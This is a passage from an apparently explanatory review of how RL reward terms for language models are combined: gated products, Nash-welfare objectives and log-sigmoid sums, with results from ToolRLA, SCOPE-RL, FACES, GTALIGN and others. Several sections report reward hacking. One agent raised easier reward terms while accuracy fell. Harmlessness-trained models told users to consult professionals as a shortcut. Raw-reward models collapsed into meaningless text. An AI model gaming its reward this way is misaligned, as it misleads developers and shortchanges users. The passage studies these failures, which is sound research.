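Correctness is itself a product of three scores. The first is 1 if every tool name is real and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of required tools that the model called, and the third is the accuracy of the parameters it passed. If the model invents a tool name but does everything else perfectly, the product is 0, whereas the average would be 0.67.

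Liu trained models with GRPO on three versions of the reward and tested them on 500 real queries from the company's own system.

| Reward | Queries with tool errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for the whole task | 21% | 82% |
| Four terms, correctness as a sum | 22% | 80% |
| Four terms, correctness as a product | 15% | 88% |

The tool error rate was seven points lower with the product than with the sum. The sum did slightly worse than a simple pass-or-fail reward, so partial credit helped here only when Liu multiplied the parts. These results come from trained models, but the benchmark is private. There is also only one result for each reward, so they do not show how much the error rate would vary between training runs.

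The product can cancel only the correctness term, so a response with zero correctness can still earn reward for its format and for using few steps. Violating financial regulations subtracts 10 points. The other three terms add up to at most 3, so a violating response scores at most −7 and ranks below every compliant one. A sum can therefore act as a strict gate if the penalty is larger than the range of the other terms. A penalty of 5 would guarantee the same ranking, but Liu found it too weak in practice, and a penalty of 20 worked no better than 10.

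Such a large penalty has the same side effect in GRPO as the logarithm of a near-zero score. Suppose four responses would have scored 1, 2, 3 and 3, but the last one breaks a rule and drops to −7. The response that scored 1 has an advantage of 0.32, so training makes it more likely even though it is the worst of the three that follow the rule. If breaking the rule had set the reward to 0 instead, the response that scored 1 would have had an advantage of −0.45.

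The penalty also depends on detecting violations. Liu's checker, which combines fixed patterns with a small classifier, missed subtler ones, such as an unsupported remark that a client was losing confidence in the market. Final training on compliance officers' preferences dealt with many of these cases, and the complete system had a violation rate of 0.8%.

Sparsity was not a serious problem for ToolRLA, because Liu first trained the model on 4,200 verified examples of tool use. At the start of reinforcement learning, 45% of responses already had a correctness score above zero, and this share rose to 78%. But because the scores were multiplied, a fault that set one of them to zero also removed the credit for the others, whereas a sum would have lost only one part. For example, the parameter accuracy score dropped to zero for two days after someone renamed a field in one of the company's systems.

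### Partial credit in a fixed order

Some tasks have a natural order in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A developer can then use products and still give partial credit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, did this for mathematics. When a model solved a problem less than half the time, they gave it a series of sub-questions leading up to the problem. A correct answer to a sub-question counted only if all the earlier answers were also correct. For m sub-questions, the reward was

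R = 0.5 · (c₁ + c₁c₂ + … + c₁c₂…cₘ)/m + 0.5 · c₁c₂…cₘ · c_main,

where each c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers the first, second and fourth of four sub-questions correctly, it gets credit for two of them, because the third answer breaks the chain.

This reward is much less sparse than a single product. With five sub-questions, each answered correctly 30% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight responses contain at least one that gets the first sub-question right. The model is still rarely rewarded for solving the whole series, but it can learn from the early sub-questions until it begins to solve later ones.

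The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on each version of the reward and measured average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, final answer only | 55.8% |
| Sub-questions shown, reward for the final answer only | 57.6% |
| Sub-questions, independent credit for each | 60.2% |
| Sub-questions, credit for an unbroken series only | 65.9% |

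The last two rows differ only in whether later answers depend on earlier ones, so they compare a sum with a sum of products fairly directly. Two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, though the researchers reduced the noise by sampling eight answers per problem. The method also needs sub-questions in a meaningful order. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such order, so a developer who put harmlessness first would be making a judgment about priorities.

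### Correctness gates and bounded factors

A second stage of SCOPE-RL uses a hard gate. A response with a wrong final answer gets zero, and one with a correct answer gets a score for the quality of its reasoning:

Q = S · (1 − 0.05r₁)(1 − 0.20r₂)(1 − 0.25r₃)(1 − 0.40r₄) · 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1)).

S is the share of steps that an AI judge labels as useful. The values r₁ to r₄ are the shares of steps that are mechanical, are redundant, needlessly reverse earlier work, or contain errors. N is the number of steps, so the last factor favors shorter solutions. Each of the four penalty factors has a lower bound, whereas in a plain product of scores a zero in any category would remove the entire reward. If half the steps contain errors, for example, the corresponding factor is still 0.8. S can be zero, however, so a correct solution with no useful steps would get zero reward.

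This design addresses the problem that all failures look alike, but Liu, Xu and colleagues did not train a model with unbounded factors for comparison. They did show that the stage as a whole makes reasoning more efficient. The average response became 16% shorter, while average accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%, which could easily be noise. When they kept the gate but replaced the step-by-step formula with one overall quality score from the judge, accuracy was 64.0% and responses were longer. They trained without a KL penalty, so the exponential formula for the soft veto does not apply to these results.

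The gate also determines which prompts the model can learn from. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all an advantage of zero, but the quality score still distinguishes between them. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero even with the quality score. The researchers therefore trained on sub-questions first, so that enough responses would pass the gate later. When they mixed the two rewards from the beginning, average accuracy was 61.0%.

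Verma (2026), a practitioner, reached a similar conclusion about the order of methods. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes the search agent mentioned earlier, whose linear reward led it to improve the easier terms at the expense of correct answers. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma replaced the linear reward with one gated on correctness, using the SiLU (or Swish) function, z · σ(z). This function reduces strongly negative inputs almost to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so a gate built on it can open gradually instead of at a sharp threshold.

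Verma recommends starting with supervised training on examples, adding partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and gating on correctness if the model learns to exploit a reward with several terms. This order makes sense because a gate is most useful once the model passes it fairly often. Verma trained the models on one or a few GPUs, and the results are better evidence that linear rewards can fail in practice than that this particular gate is the best replacement.

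Developers must also decide what reward to give a response that fails the gate. Rombach and colleagues compared a reward of zero with a negative reward for invalid diagrams. The negative reward made Qwen 2.5 14B less likely to produce nearly the same template every time, but it had no measurable effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rescoring existing responses

Training a separate model for every rule takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes apply several rules to the same set of responses. *FACES* did this with 1,829 responses in the comparison described earlier, in which only the linear rule placed any critical failures in the top-ranked quarter.

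The gated rule averages three scores for understanding the user, then multiplies the average by a score for the choice of support strategy and another for the final reply:

R = (visual + emotion + situation)/3 · strategy · reply.

The researchers averaged the first three scores because they worried that multiplying all five would make training too sensitive to noise. The visual score might cause this because it is 1 if a response's description matches the image closely enough and 0 otherwise. A geometric mean of all five scores is therefore zero for every response that misses this one threshold. Under the gated rule, missing it lowers the average by at most a third of a point.

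The drop in critical failures from 2.4% to zero is less impressive than it seems. The researchers defined a critical failure as a strategy or reply score in the bottom quarter, and the gated rule multiplies by these two scores, so it was almost certain to rank such responses lower. The average strategy score among the top-ranked responses was only slightly higher under the gated rule than under the linear one, at 0.343 against 0.325, or about 2.4 against 2.3 on the judge's five-point scale. It was lowest under the geometric mean, at 0.313. The 11 failures that the linear rule had ranked highly scored between 3% and 9% lower than the gated rule's top choices on measures that did not come from the same judge. This suggests that the failures were somewhat worse but not disastrous.

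A ranking of the whole set also overstates the gated rule's effect in GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. A critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of prompt groups under the linear rule and 11.1% under the gated rule. The difference may be small partly because some groups contain only critical failures, so no aggregation rule could reinforce a good response.

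*FACES* also reports results from training the full method without gating. The gap in measured empathy between the model's replies and the reference replies grew from 0.364 to 0.406. One measure of similarity in wording fell from 20.6 to 20.0, while another rose from 9.7 to 9.8. These differences point in the same direction as the rescoring results but are much smaller than the effects in molecule design and tool use.

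## Nash-product objectives

The product that penalizes a lopsided response is also used in economics as a formula for fairness between people. John Nash derived it in 1950 while studying how two parties should share the gains from an agreement. Some language model papers use both Nash's formula and the arguments for it. But those arguments are about what each party gets on average, whereas the products discussed so far apply to the scores of a single response.

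### Nash's bargaining solution

Suppose two parties can choose among several agreements. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback level of utility, and the two levels together form the disagreement point (d₁, d₂). The parties can also agree on a lottery between agreements, which each values by its expected utility. Nash required a rule for choosing the agreement to satisfy four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off.
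- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in other units, or from another zero, does not change the choice, provided that the fallback level is converted too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not choose does not change the choice.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximize the Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), over agreements that leave neither party below its fallback.

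The proof uses scale invariance to choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No agreement can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a larger product. We then add every other pair of utilities with a total of at most 2. This larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1). Removing the added pairs cannot change the choice.

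*S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes the Nash bargaining solution as a fair and Pareto-efficient division of joint gains. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended the Nash product to a society of any size, taking a state that is terrible for everyone as the zero point. The resulting Nash social welfare function is often written as a geometric mean, and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that its logarithm is known as proportional fairness.

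### Changing the units and moving the fallback

Suppose a developer has to choose one of three trained models from their average scores on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Scores | Sum | Product | Sum, harmlessness × 10 | Product, harmlessness × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 2) | 13 | 22 | 31 | 220 |
| B | (7, 5) | 12 | 35 | 57 | 350 |
| C | (2, 8) | 10 | 16 | 82 | 160 |

Multiplying the harmlessness scores by 10 moves model C from last place to first when models are ranked by the sum of their scores. The ranking by product stays the same, as it did with the geometric mean earlier. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a practical advantage, since developers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

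Moving the disagreement point does change the choice. The table above puts it at (0, 0).

| Model | Product of gains over (5, 0) | Product of gains over (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Below the fallback |
| B | 10 | 7 |
| C | Below the fallback | 8 |

Raising the fallback for helpfulness or harmlessness favors the model that scores highest on that criterion. A higher fallback shrinks every model's gain, so each further point is a larger proportional increase. With very low fallbacks, such as (−100, −100), one more point is a tiny proportional increase on either criterion, and the product ranks the models A, B, C, as the sum does.

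This is an awkward fit for reward models, whose scores have a definite unit, log-odds, but an arbitrary zero.

In their theory of RLHF with several parties, Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep them all positive. They note that different constants can lead to different optimal models, even though they all fit the preference data equally well. For example, suppose two options give the parties rewards of (1, 0) and (0.45, 0.45). After the constant is added, the product is higher for the balanced option if the constant is below about 2.03, and higher for the unequal option if it is above. A constant chosen only to keep rewards positive can therefore remove the preference for balance.

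Xiong and Singh set the zero point differently, by requiring every criterion to have the same average reward under a known base policy. Subtracting that average from each reward would make the base policy the disagreement point, which is a natural choice because a developer who rejects the trained model still has the base model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A method with a similar name has nothing to do with bargaining. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another, without giving either a score. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

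π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

This is a Nash equilibrium, another of Nash's ideas, in a game between two policies. The objective contains no product of rewards and no separate criteria. The equilibrium is useful when preferences form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, people on the whole prefer the second response to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third. With equal numbers of three types of people, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

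### A product of averages and an average of products

The main choice in a Nash-style objective is whether to average scores before or after multiplying them. Three models with the same average scores show the difference.

| Responses | Average scores | Product of averages | Average product | Average geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 1), half (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
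| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Every response from the second model fails one of the two criteria, but the product of averages is the same for this model as for the others. The average product equals the product of averages plus the covariance of the two scores, so only the average product depends on whether good scores occur in the same response. The covariance is 0.25 for the first model and −0.25 for the second.

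The average product also favors all-or-nothing behavior. It is twice as high for the first model as for the third, although half of the first model's responses are bad on everything. The average geometric mean is the same for both. Developers who want each response to be adequate therefore need to decide both when to multiply and how much risk of complete failure to accept.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the scalarized expected returns approach averages each objective and then combines the averages, while the expected scalarized returns approach combines the objectives first and then averages the results. Weighted sums give the same result either way. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out that the two approaches can favor different policies when the combining function is nonlinear, such as one that requires a minimum on each objective. *AETDICE* (2026) notes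 that averaging first and then applying a concave function promotes balance only between the averages.

According to *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), averaging rewards before combining them is right when the average over many episodes matters, and combining them first is right when each episode matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos and cares about average speed and power use with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Someone who asks a chatbot about drain cleaner is more like the patient, because a safe answer to another user does not help them.

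Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve several timescales. A worker can suffer from one large dose of a toxic substance, a month of moderate doses or years of small ones, and the best schedule for one kind of exposure may not be best for another. Similarly, a series of replies in a conversation may be harmful even if each reply is acceptable on its own.

Training on a product of averages amounts to training on a weighted sum whose weights change. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the derivative of the Nash product weights each reward rᵢ by 1/Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the policy's current average for that reward. If a model averages 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the weights are 1.25 and 5. A response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness contributes 1.25, and one with the reverse scores contributes 5. A response that scores 0.5 on both contributes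 3.125, halfway between the two.

The weights push the model toward the neglected criterion, but they do not favor balance within a response, because a high score on one criterion can always compensate for a low score on the other. Once both averages reach 0.5, these three responses all contribute the same amount. If the objective is the logarithm of the product minus a KL penalty, a fixed weighted sum with the final weights would produce the same optimal model.

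Nash's axioms support multiplying expected rewards, because the parties in his bargaining problem bargain over expected utilities. The axioms do not directly support multiplying the scores that each response receives, which is closer to a logical AND.

### Additive independence and multiplicative utility

Choosing between the first two models in the table is a standard test of additive independence in decision analysis. A person's preferences satisfy additive independence if they depend only on how often each level of each attribute occurs, not on which levels occur together. Both models score 1 half the time and 0 half the time on each criterion, so someone with such preferences would be indifferent between them. Under expected utility theory, additive independence holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of functions, one for each attribute.

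Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multiplicative utility allows other preferences. For two criteria, with u₁ and u₂ running from 0 to 1, it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The constant k₁ is the utility of (1, 0), a response that is perfect on the first criterion and worst on the second, and k₂ is the utility of (0, 1). A developer can find k₁ by deciding what chance of getting (1, 1) rather than (0, 0) would be as good as getting (1, 0) for certain. If both constants are 0.2, a model that gives (1, 1) or (0, 0) with equal probability has an expected utility of 0.5, and one that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) has 0.2. If both constants are 0.5, the function is a plain sum and the models tie. If both are zero, the function is a pure product.

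The formula assumes that attitudes to risk on one criterion do not depend on the level of the other. This assumption can fail when the value of more detail depends on whether the answer is correct, as in the earlier medical example.

Taking logarithms removes the product's sensitivity to which scores occur together. Suppose each response has two scores, each a probability of being good on one criterion. One model's responses score (0.9, 0.9) half the time and (0.1, 0.1) otherwise, while another's alternate between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average products are 0.41 and 0.09, but the average sum of logarithms is −2.41 for both. The log-sigmoid sum therefore satisfies additive independence, even though it ranks single responses by joint probability. The reward is still highest for (0.9, 0.9), so training favors such responses wherever the model can produce them. But when the model cannot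 avoid some low scores, the average reward does not depend on whether they occur in the same response.

### Are criteria like parties?

Xiong and Singh write that axioms from social choice theory such as monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance "apply to multi-objective aggregation as well". *Balancing Act* (2024) similarly treats the clauses of a stated preference as voters when choosing among reward functions designed by a language model. It scores each candidate function on every clause, then applies a utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian rule to the scores.

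Some axioms carry over easily to criteria. If one model is better on one criterion and no worse on the others, a developer should rank it higher, whether or not the criteria represent people. Scale invariance is useful when the criteria's units are arbitrary. Criteria can also stand in for people's interests. For example, helpfulness mostly serves the user, and harmlessness often protects someone outside the conversation.

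Symmetry is harder to justify. People can claim equal treatment because each has a life that can go well or badly, but that reason doesn't apply to a criterion such as brevity, which can fairly be given less weight than safety. The number of people is also a fact about the world, whereas a developer decides how many criteria to use, and including the same criterion twice doubles its weight.

Scale invariance can also be a disadvantage. Halving any criterion's score halves the product, so a drop in politeness from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as the same drop in safety. If the units measure the importance of each criterion, the product discards that information.

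The strongest reason for caution about Nash welfare over average rewards is that it allows a model to satisfy different rewards on different prompts. This suits rewards that represent groups of users, since two groups may reasonably accept a model that follows one group's preferences on half the prompts and the other's on the rest. The same reasoning does not justify a model that alternates between useful, dangerous answers and useless, safe ones. To combine criteria such as usefulness and safety, a developer needs a rule that applies to each response, and has to justify it by how the criteria together make an answer good.

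### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues study the case closest to Nash's. Each party compares pairs of responses, and the developer knows which party made each comparison but cannot collect more data. The method estimates a separate reward function for each party, assuming they all depend on the same small set of features. It then identifies which reward functions are plausible given the data and chooses the policy with the highest Nash welfare in the worst plausible case. This pessimism guards against choosing a policy because its reward was overestimated.

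With n comparisons per party, the upper bound on the loss in Nash welfare relative to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound. The utilitarian rule, which averages the parties' values, and the egalitarian rule, which takes the lowest, have bounds of the same order. The Nash bound relies partly on the added constant, which keeps every party's value well above zero, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to small errors near zero.

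The guarantees cover only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, but these policies can still favor different rewards on different prompts. In the earlier example, Nash welfare selects (0.5, 0.5) over (1, 0) and (0, 1). But with two equally common prompts of this kind, choosing the (1, 0) response on one and the (0, 1) response on the other achieves the same average rewards as choosing (0.5, 0.5) on both.

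The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses to each. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than estimating each party's rewards independently did. A single reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons did worse, and more data did not close the gap. It also did worse on average welfare and on the worst-off party's welfare. These results support keeping the parties' data separate, but the researchers did not train a language model or compare policies optimized for different welfare functions.

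### GTALIGN

*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each response a reward of √(UL), where U is "user welfare" and L is "LLM welfare". U gives a weight of 0.5 to answer quality, 0.2 to length and 0.3 to keeping the reasoning short. L gives 0.4 to answer quality, 0.2 to length, and a combined 0.4 to following a required reasoning format and correctly analyzing a table of payoffs.

Multiplying U and L prevents one total from compensating for the other, but each is a weighted sum, so the criteria within it can still compensate for one another. The product therefore does not require a good answer. A response with a worthless answer and perfect scores on everything else has U = 0.5 and L = 0.6, for a reward of 0.55, while a response with a perfect answer and zero on everything else has U = 0.5 and L = 0.4, for a reward of 0.45.

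Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with PPO on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. They compared four rewards: U alone, L alone, an equally weighted sum and √(UL). Compared with the best alternative on each task, training on √(UL) raised the average of √(UL) by 7.2% and answer quality by 4.9%. The first gain is unsurprising because √(UL) was also the training objective. Comparing U and L on individual questions is more informative. In mathematics, the model trained on √(UL) did better on both than the sum-trained model for 106 questions and worse on both for 35. Results were mixed for the other 196.

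But the gains may not come from a better trade-off between the two totals.

| Task | U and L after training on the sum | Total | U and L after training on √(UL) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.918 | 0.417, 0.611 | 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 1.177 | 0.465, 0.753 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 1.416 | 0.656, 0.816 | 1.472 |
| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 1.424 | 0.622, 0.824 | 1.446 |

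The model trained on √(UL) also has a higher sum on every task, although the other model was trained to maximize that sum. If both runs had reached their optimum, the model trained on the sum should have scored at least as high on it, apart from small differences between training and test questions. The geometric mean may have been easier to learn from, or the runs may have differed by chance, so the table does not isolate the effect of preferring balance between U and L.

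The safety results are also inconsistent. The sum-trained model has an answer score of 0.609 on one measure, against 0.980 for √(UL), but accuracies of 94% and 97% on another. The published instructions for the AI judge give a plain refusal 1 point and a refusal with a safe alternative 0.5, the reverse of the scoring described in the paper. In a small study with three human raters, average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5 after training on √(UL) and 3.73 after supervised training alone. The raters did not assess the sum-trained model.

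Zhu and colleagues justify choosing √(UL) over other welfare functions on theoretical grounds. They require a function that treats U and L alike, increases with each and is zero when either is zero. They argue that the geometric mean is the only power mean that meets these conditions, but the harmonic mean also meets them. Scale invariance would single out the geometric mean, but it is not one of the conditions. They did not train a model on the minimum or the harmonic mean. Their training prompt also includes an instruction to choose the action with the highest sum of payoffs, not the highest product.

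### A comparison of seven rules

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compared seven rules for combining scores from several preference models, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the median and the geometric mean, which the paper calls the Bernoulli-Nash function. Williams trained a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, using judgments from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Williams then used PPO to train language models on each response's combined score.

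For GPT-2 medium, all seven rules produced models that GPT-4 Turbo clearly preferred to one trained with a single preference model. The differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise". The rules Williams tested as predictors of human preferences were also about equally accurate. Williams suggests splitting the judgment into separate principles may matter more than how the scores are combined.

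This is reasonable evidence that the choice of rule had little effect on overall preference in that setting, but much weaker evidence that the rules prevent failures on individual criteria equally well. The comparison used one small model, about a twentieth the size of Llama 2 7B. The judge chose the better of two responses overall, so a rule that eliminated a rare but serious failure might barely change the win rate. Human raters compared only models trained with the weighted sum against the single-preference baseline.

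When Williams fitted the weighted sum to the human preference data, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A rule that enforces every principle could therefore look worse on these data if it made the model less sycophantic.

It is also unclear how much the geometric mean differed from a sum in practice. Preference model scores can be negative, and the paper does not explain how they were made positive. Adding a large constant would have made the geometric mean rank responses almost exactly as an unweighted sum does. A very low disagreement point has the same effect on a Nash product, for the same reason.

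A more informative test would fix the zero point for each criterion, train several models with each rule and report how often individual responses fail on each criterion. It would also need to distinguish these rules from methods that apply Nash bargaining to training updates instead of rewards. One such method is Nash-MTL, which *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies to the gradients in GRPO.

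## The log-sigmoid sum under increasing optimization

The log-sigmoid sum uses a reference score for each criterion, so experiments can check whether training produces responses that score above every reference. In the first such experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time and then on two together. They varied the KL penalty so they could compare the transformed and raw rewards at similar distances from the starting model.

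### Training on one criterion

The researchers used Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, about 44,000 and 42,000 examples respectively. They used half of each set to train the reward models and half for reinforcement learning. Both reward models started from T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM-2-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, on the preferred replies in the helpfulness data, then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength.

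Two models evaluated the responses. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data but not used in reinforcement learning. A response won if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or above the 95th for harmlessness. The second, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, compared each response with one from the starting model. With both evaluators, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every KL divergence.

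The raw and transformed rewards needed different penalties to reach the same divergences. The log-sigmoid increases little above the reference, so at the same γ it moves a model less than the raw reward does. For helpfulness, the weakest penalty was γ = 0.088 with the raw reward and 0.020 with the transformed one.

At a similar divergence, the transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop in very high scores as less reward hacking. But these scores came from the reward model used in training, and a reward that levels off at high scores will produce fewer of them whether or not those scores are mistaken. A comparison with T5-XXL's scores is better evidence, and it showed less overoptimization with the transformed reward, most clearly among responses with high training scores.

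The researchers also counted two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward often formatted their answers as lists, which *Helping or Herding?* had already reported. Models trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a professional. Both habits were much less common with the transformed reward. However, the researchers found the second habit by looking for recurring topics in a raw-reward model's responses, and they counted it by searching for words such as "therapist", "doctor" and "lawyer". This method would miss any new shortcut that the transformed reward encouraged, and it also counts responses in which seeing a doctor is good advice.

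Neither part of the transform worked alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a constant reference of 0 did worse than using the raw reward. The test covered only helpfulness, so it supports setting a reference for each prompt but doesn't show how much the references contribute to combining rewards as a logical AND.

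### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

For the combined experiment, Wang and colleagues used prompts only from the helpfulness data. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with weights summing to one. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the ones that did best on the evaluation, 0.5 for best-of-k and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. A response now won only if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria.

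The log-sigmoid sum had a higher win rate than the weighted sum in best-of-k sampling with k up to 191, and at every KL divergence in reinforcement learning. The gap was largest at high divergences, where the weighted sum's win rate fell.

The researchers attribute these gains to conjunction and reduced reward hacking. Best-of-k and lightly trained models stay close to the starting model, so they have little opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. Even at k = 191, the KL divergence of best-of-k is only about 4.3. The researchers therefore attribute the gains in these cases mainly to conjunction, and the much larger gains at high divergence to both effects.

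The best-of-k results support the first part of this explanation. Best-of-k depends only on how a rule ranks responses, so any difference must come from how the rule trades one score against the other. But conjunction may not explain the whole difference. The response with the highest raw sum out of 191 often has an unusually high score on one criterion, and such scores are more likely than most to be overestimates. Because the log-sigmoid increases little at very high scores, it can also avoid selecting some of these overestimated responses in best-of-k.

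At high divergence, the two effects are even harder to separate. Wang and colleagues found that combining raw rewards made reward hacking worse than training on one reward. The weighted sum rewarded very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. The model kept its helpfulness score up by exploiting the helpfulness reward model more than before. If this explanation is right, compensation was a cause of reward hacking, and limiting compensation would reduce both problems.

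The joint distribution of the two scores gives more direct evidence of conjunction. The researchers plotted it for best-of-191 and for models trained with reinforcement learning to a divergence of about 14. In the starting model, responses with higher helpfulness scores tended to have lower harmlessness scores. This limited best-of-k, which can only select from the starting model's responses, whereas reinforcement learning could shift the whole distribution. With both methods, the log-sigmoid sum produced more responses with similar scores on the two criteria, and the weighted sum produced more with one score far above the other. Two similar scores can both be low, but together with the higher win rate, this pattern suggests that the log-sigmoid sum limited compensation in practice.

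### What the combined evaluation measured

The definition of a win closely matches what the log-sigmoid sum rewards. In best-of-k, the sum's reference values were the starting model's estimated median scores, and a win meant exceeding the median on both criteria. The weighted sum had no such target. The result therefore shows that the rule did what its designers intended when scored by a different reward model, but not that users would prefer the responses.

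A win was also fairly easy to achieve, since a quarter of the starting model's own responses would exceed both medians if the two scores were independent. The win rate also doesn't measure how badly a response fails. A very helpful answer that scores just below the median for harmlessness counts as a loss, just as a dangerous answer does. One rule could therefore have a higher win rate than another and still produce more of the worst failures. Such failures were probably rare here, because people wrote the prompts to ask for help, not to provoke harmful answers.

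T5-XXL is larger than the models that supplied the rewards, so it could detect some of their mistakes, and its scores did show the weighted sum's decline. But it learned from the same human choices, so if annotators tended to favor confident or well-formatted answers regardless of content, all three models could have learned that preference. *Helping or Herding?* similarly found that scoring a response with several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. PaLM 2 provided a check from outside the preference data, but only for the models trained on one criterion, so the main evidence for the AND depends on T5-XXL alone.

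The researchers also chose the references by hand and say their choices are probably not optimal. Without results for other references, it is hard to know how much the gain depends on the ones they chose. The comparison did give the baseline some advantage, because its weight was tuned on the evaluation metric. But the comparison left out the minimum and other concave rules, so the gain may come from diminishing returns in general rather than from the log-sigmoid in particular.

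### A harder test with a single reward

Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a single reward in a 2025 study, revised in November 2026. They used the small model Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferred and rejected responses that had about 33,000 training examples after filtering. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They trained with PPO for one pass through the data, using a KL penalty of 0.005, and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, as Wang and colleagues had done for helpfulness.

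They compared eight ways of limiting reward hacking, including their own proposal, Preference As Reward (PAR). PAR takes the difference between a response's score and the score of a reference response from the starting model, applies a plain sigmoid, and averages the result over ten reference responses. Min-max scaling maps each reward to its position between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

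The table shows results after one pass, judged by DeepSeek-V3, a separate language model. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are adjusted for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. MT-Bench scores are for short conversations and range from 0 to 10.

| Training reward | Adjusted win rate | MT-Bench score | Length relative to starting model |
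|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 1.00 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2.23 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1.73 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1.19 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1.29 |
| PAR (centered sigmoid) | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1.34 |

The model trained on the raw reward collapsed, and its responses included long strings of technical words with almost no meaning. The log-sigmoid prevented this collapse, but on the test set the reward model's scores still diverged from the win rate. The final model was slightly worse than the starting model on the adjusted win rate and slightly better on the other measures, with an unadjusted win rate of 53.8%. Its answers were 73% longer.

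These results describe the models at a fixed stopping point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best version of the model saved during training. Its main benefit is keeping the win rate high for longer, so developers don't need to stop at exactly the right time. The log-sigmoid may likewise have produced a better model earlier in training, in which case its low final score reflects how briefly the improvement lasted rather than its size.

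### Critic stability

Fu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to PPO's critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly. Its errors produce extreme advantages and therefore overly large updates. A sigmoid limits rewards in both directions, while the log-sigmoid has no lower limit.

The researchers support this explanation with a theorem. If the reward at every token is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − δ)², where the discount factor δ reduces the value of later rewards. They used δ = 0.999, so the bound is 1,000,000, which is far too large to show that training will be stable. The training curves are stronger evidence, since the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

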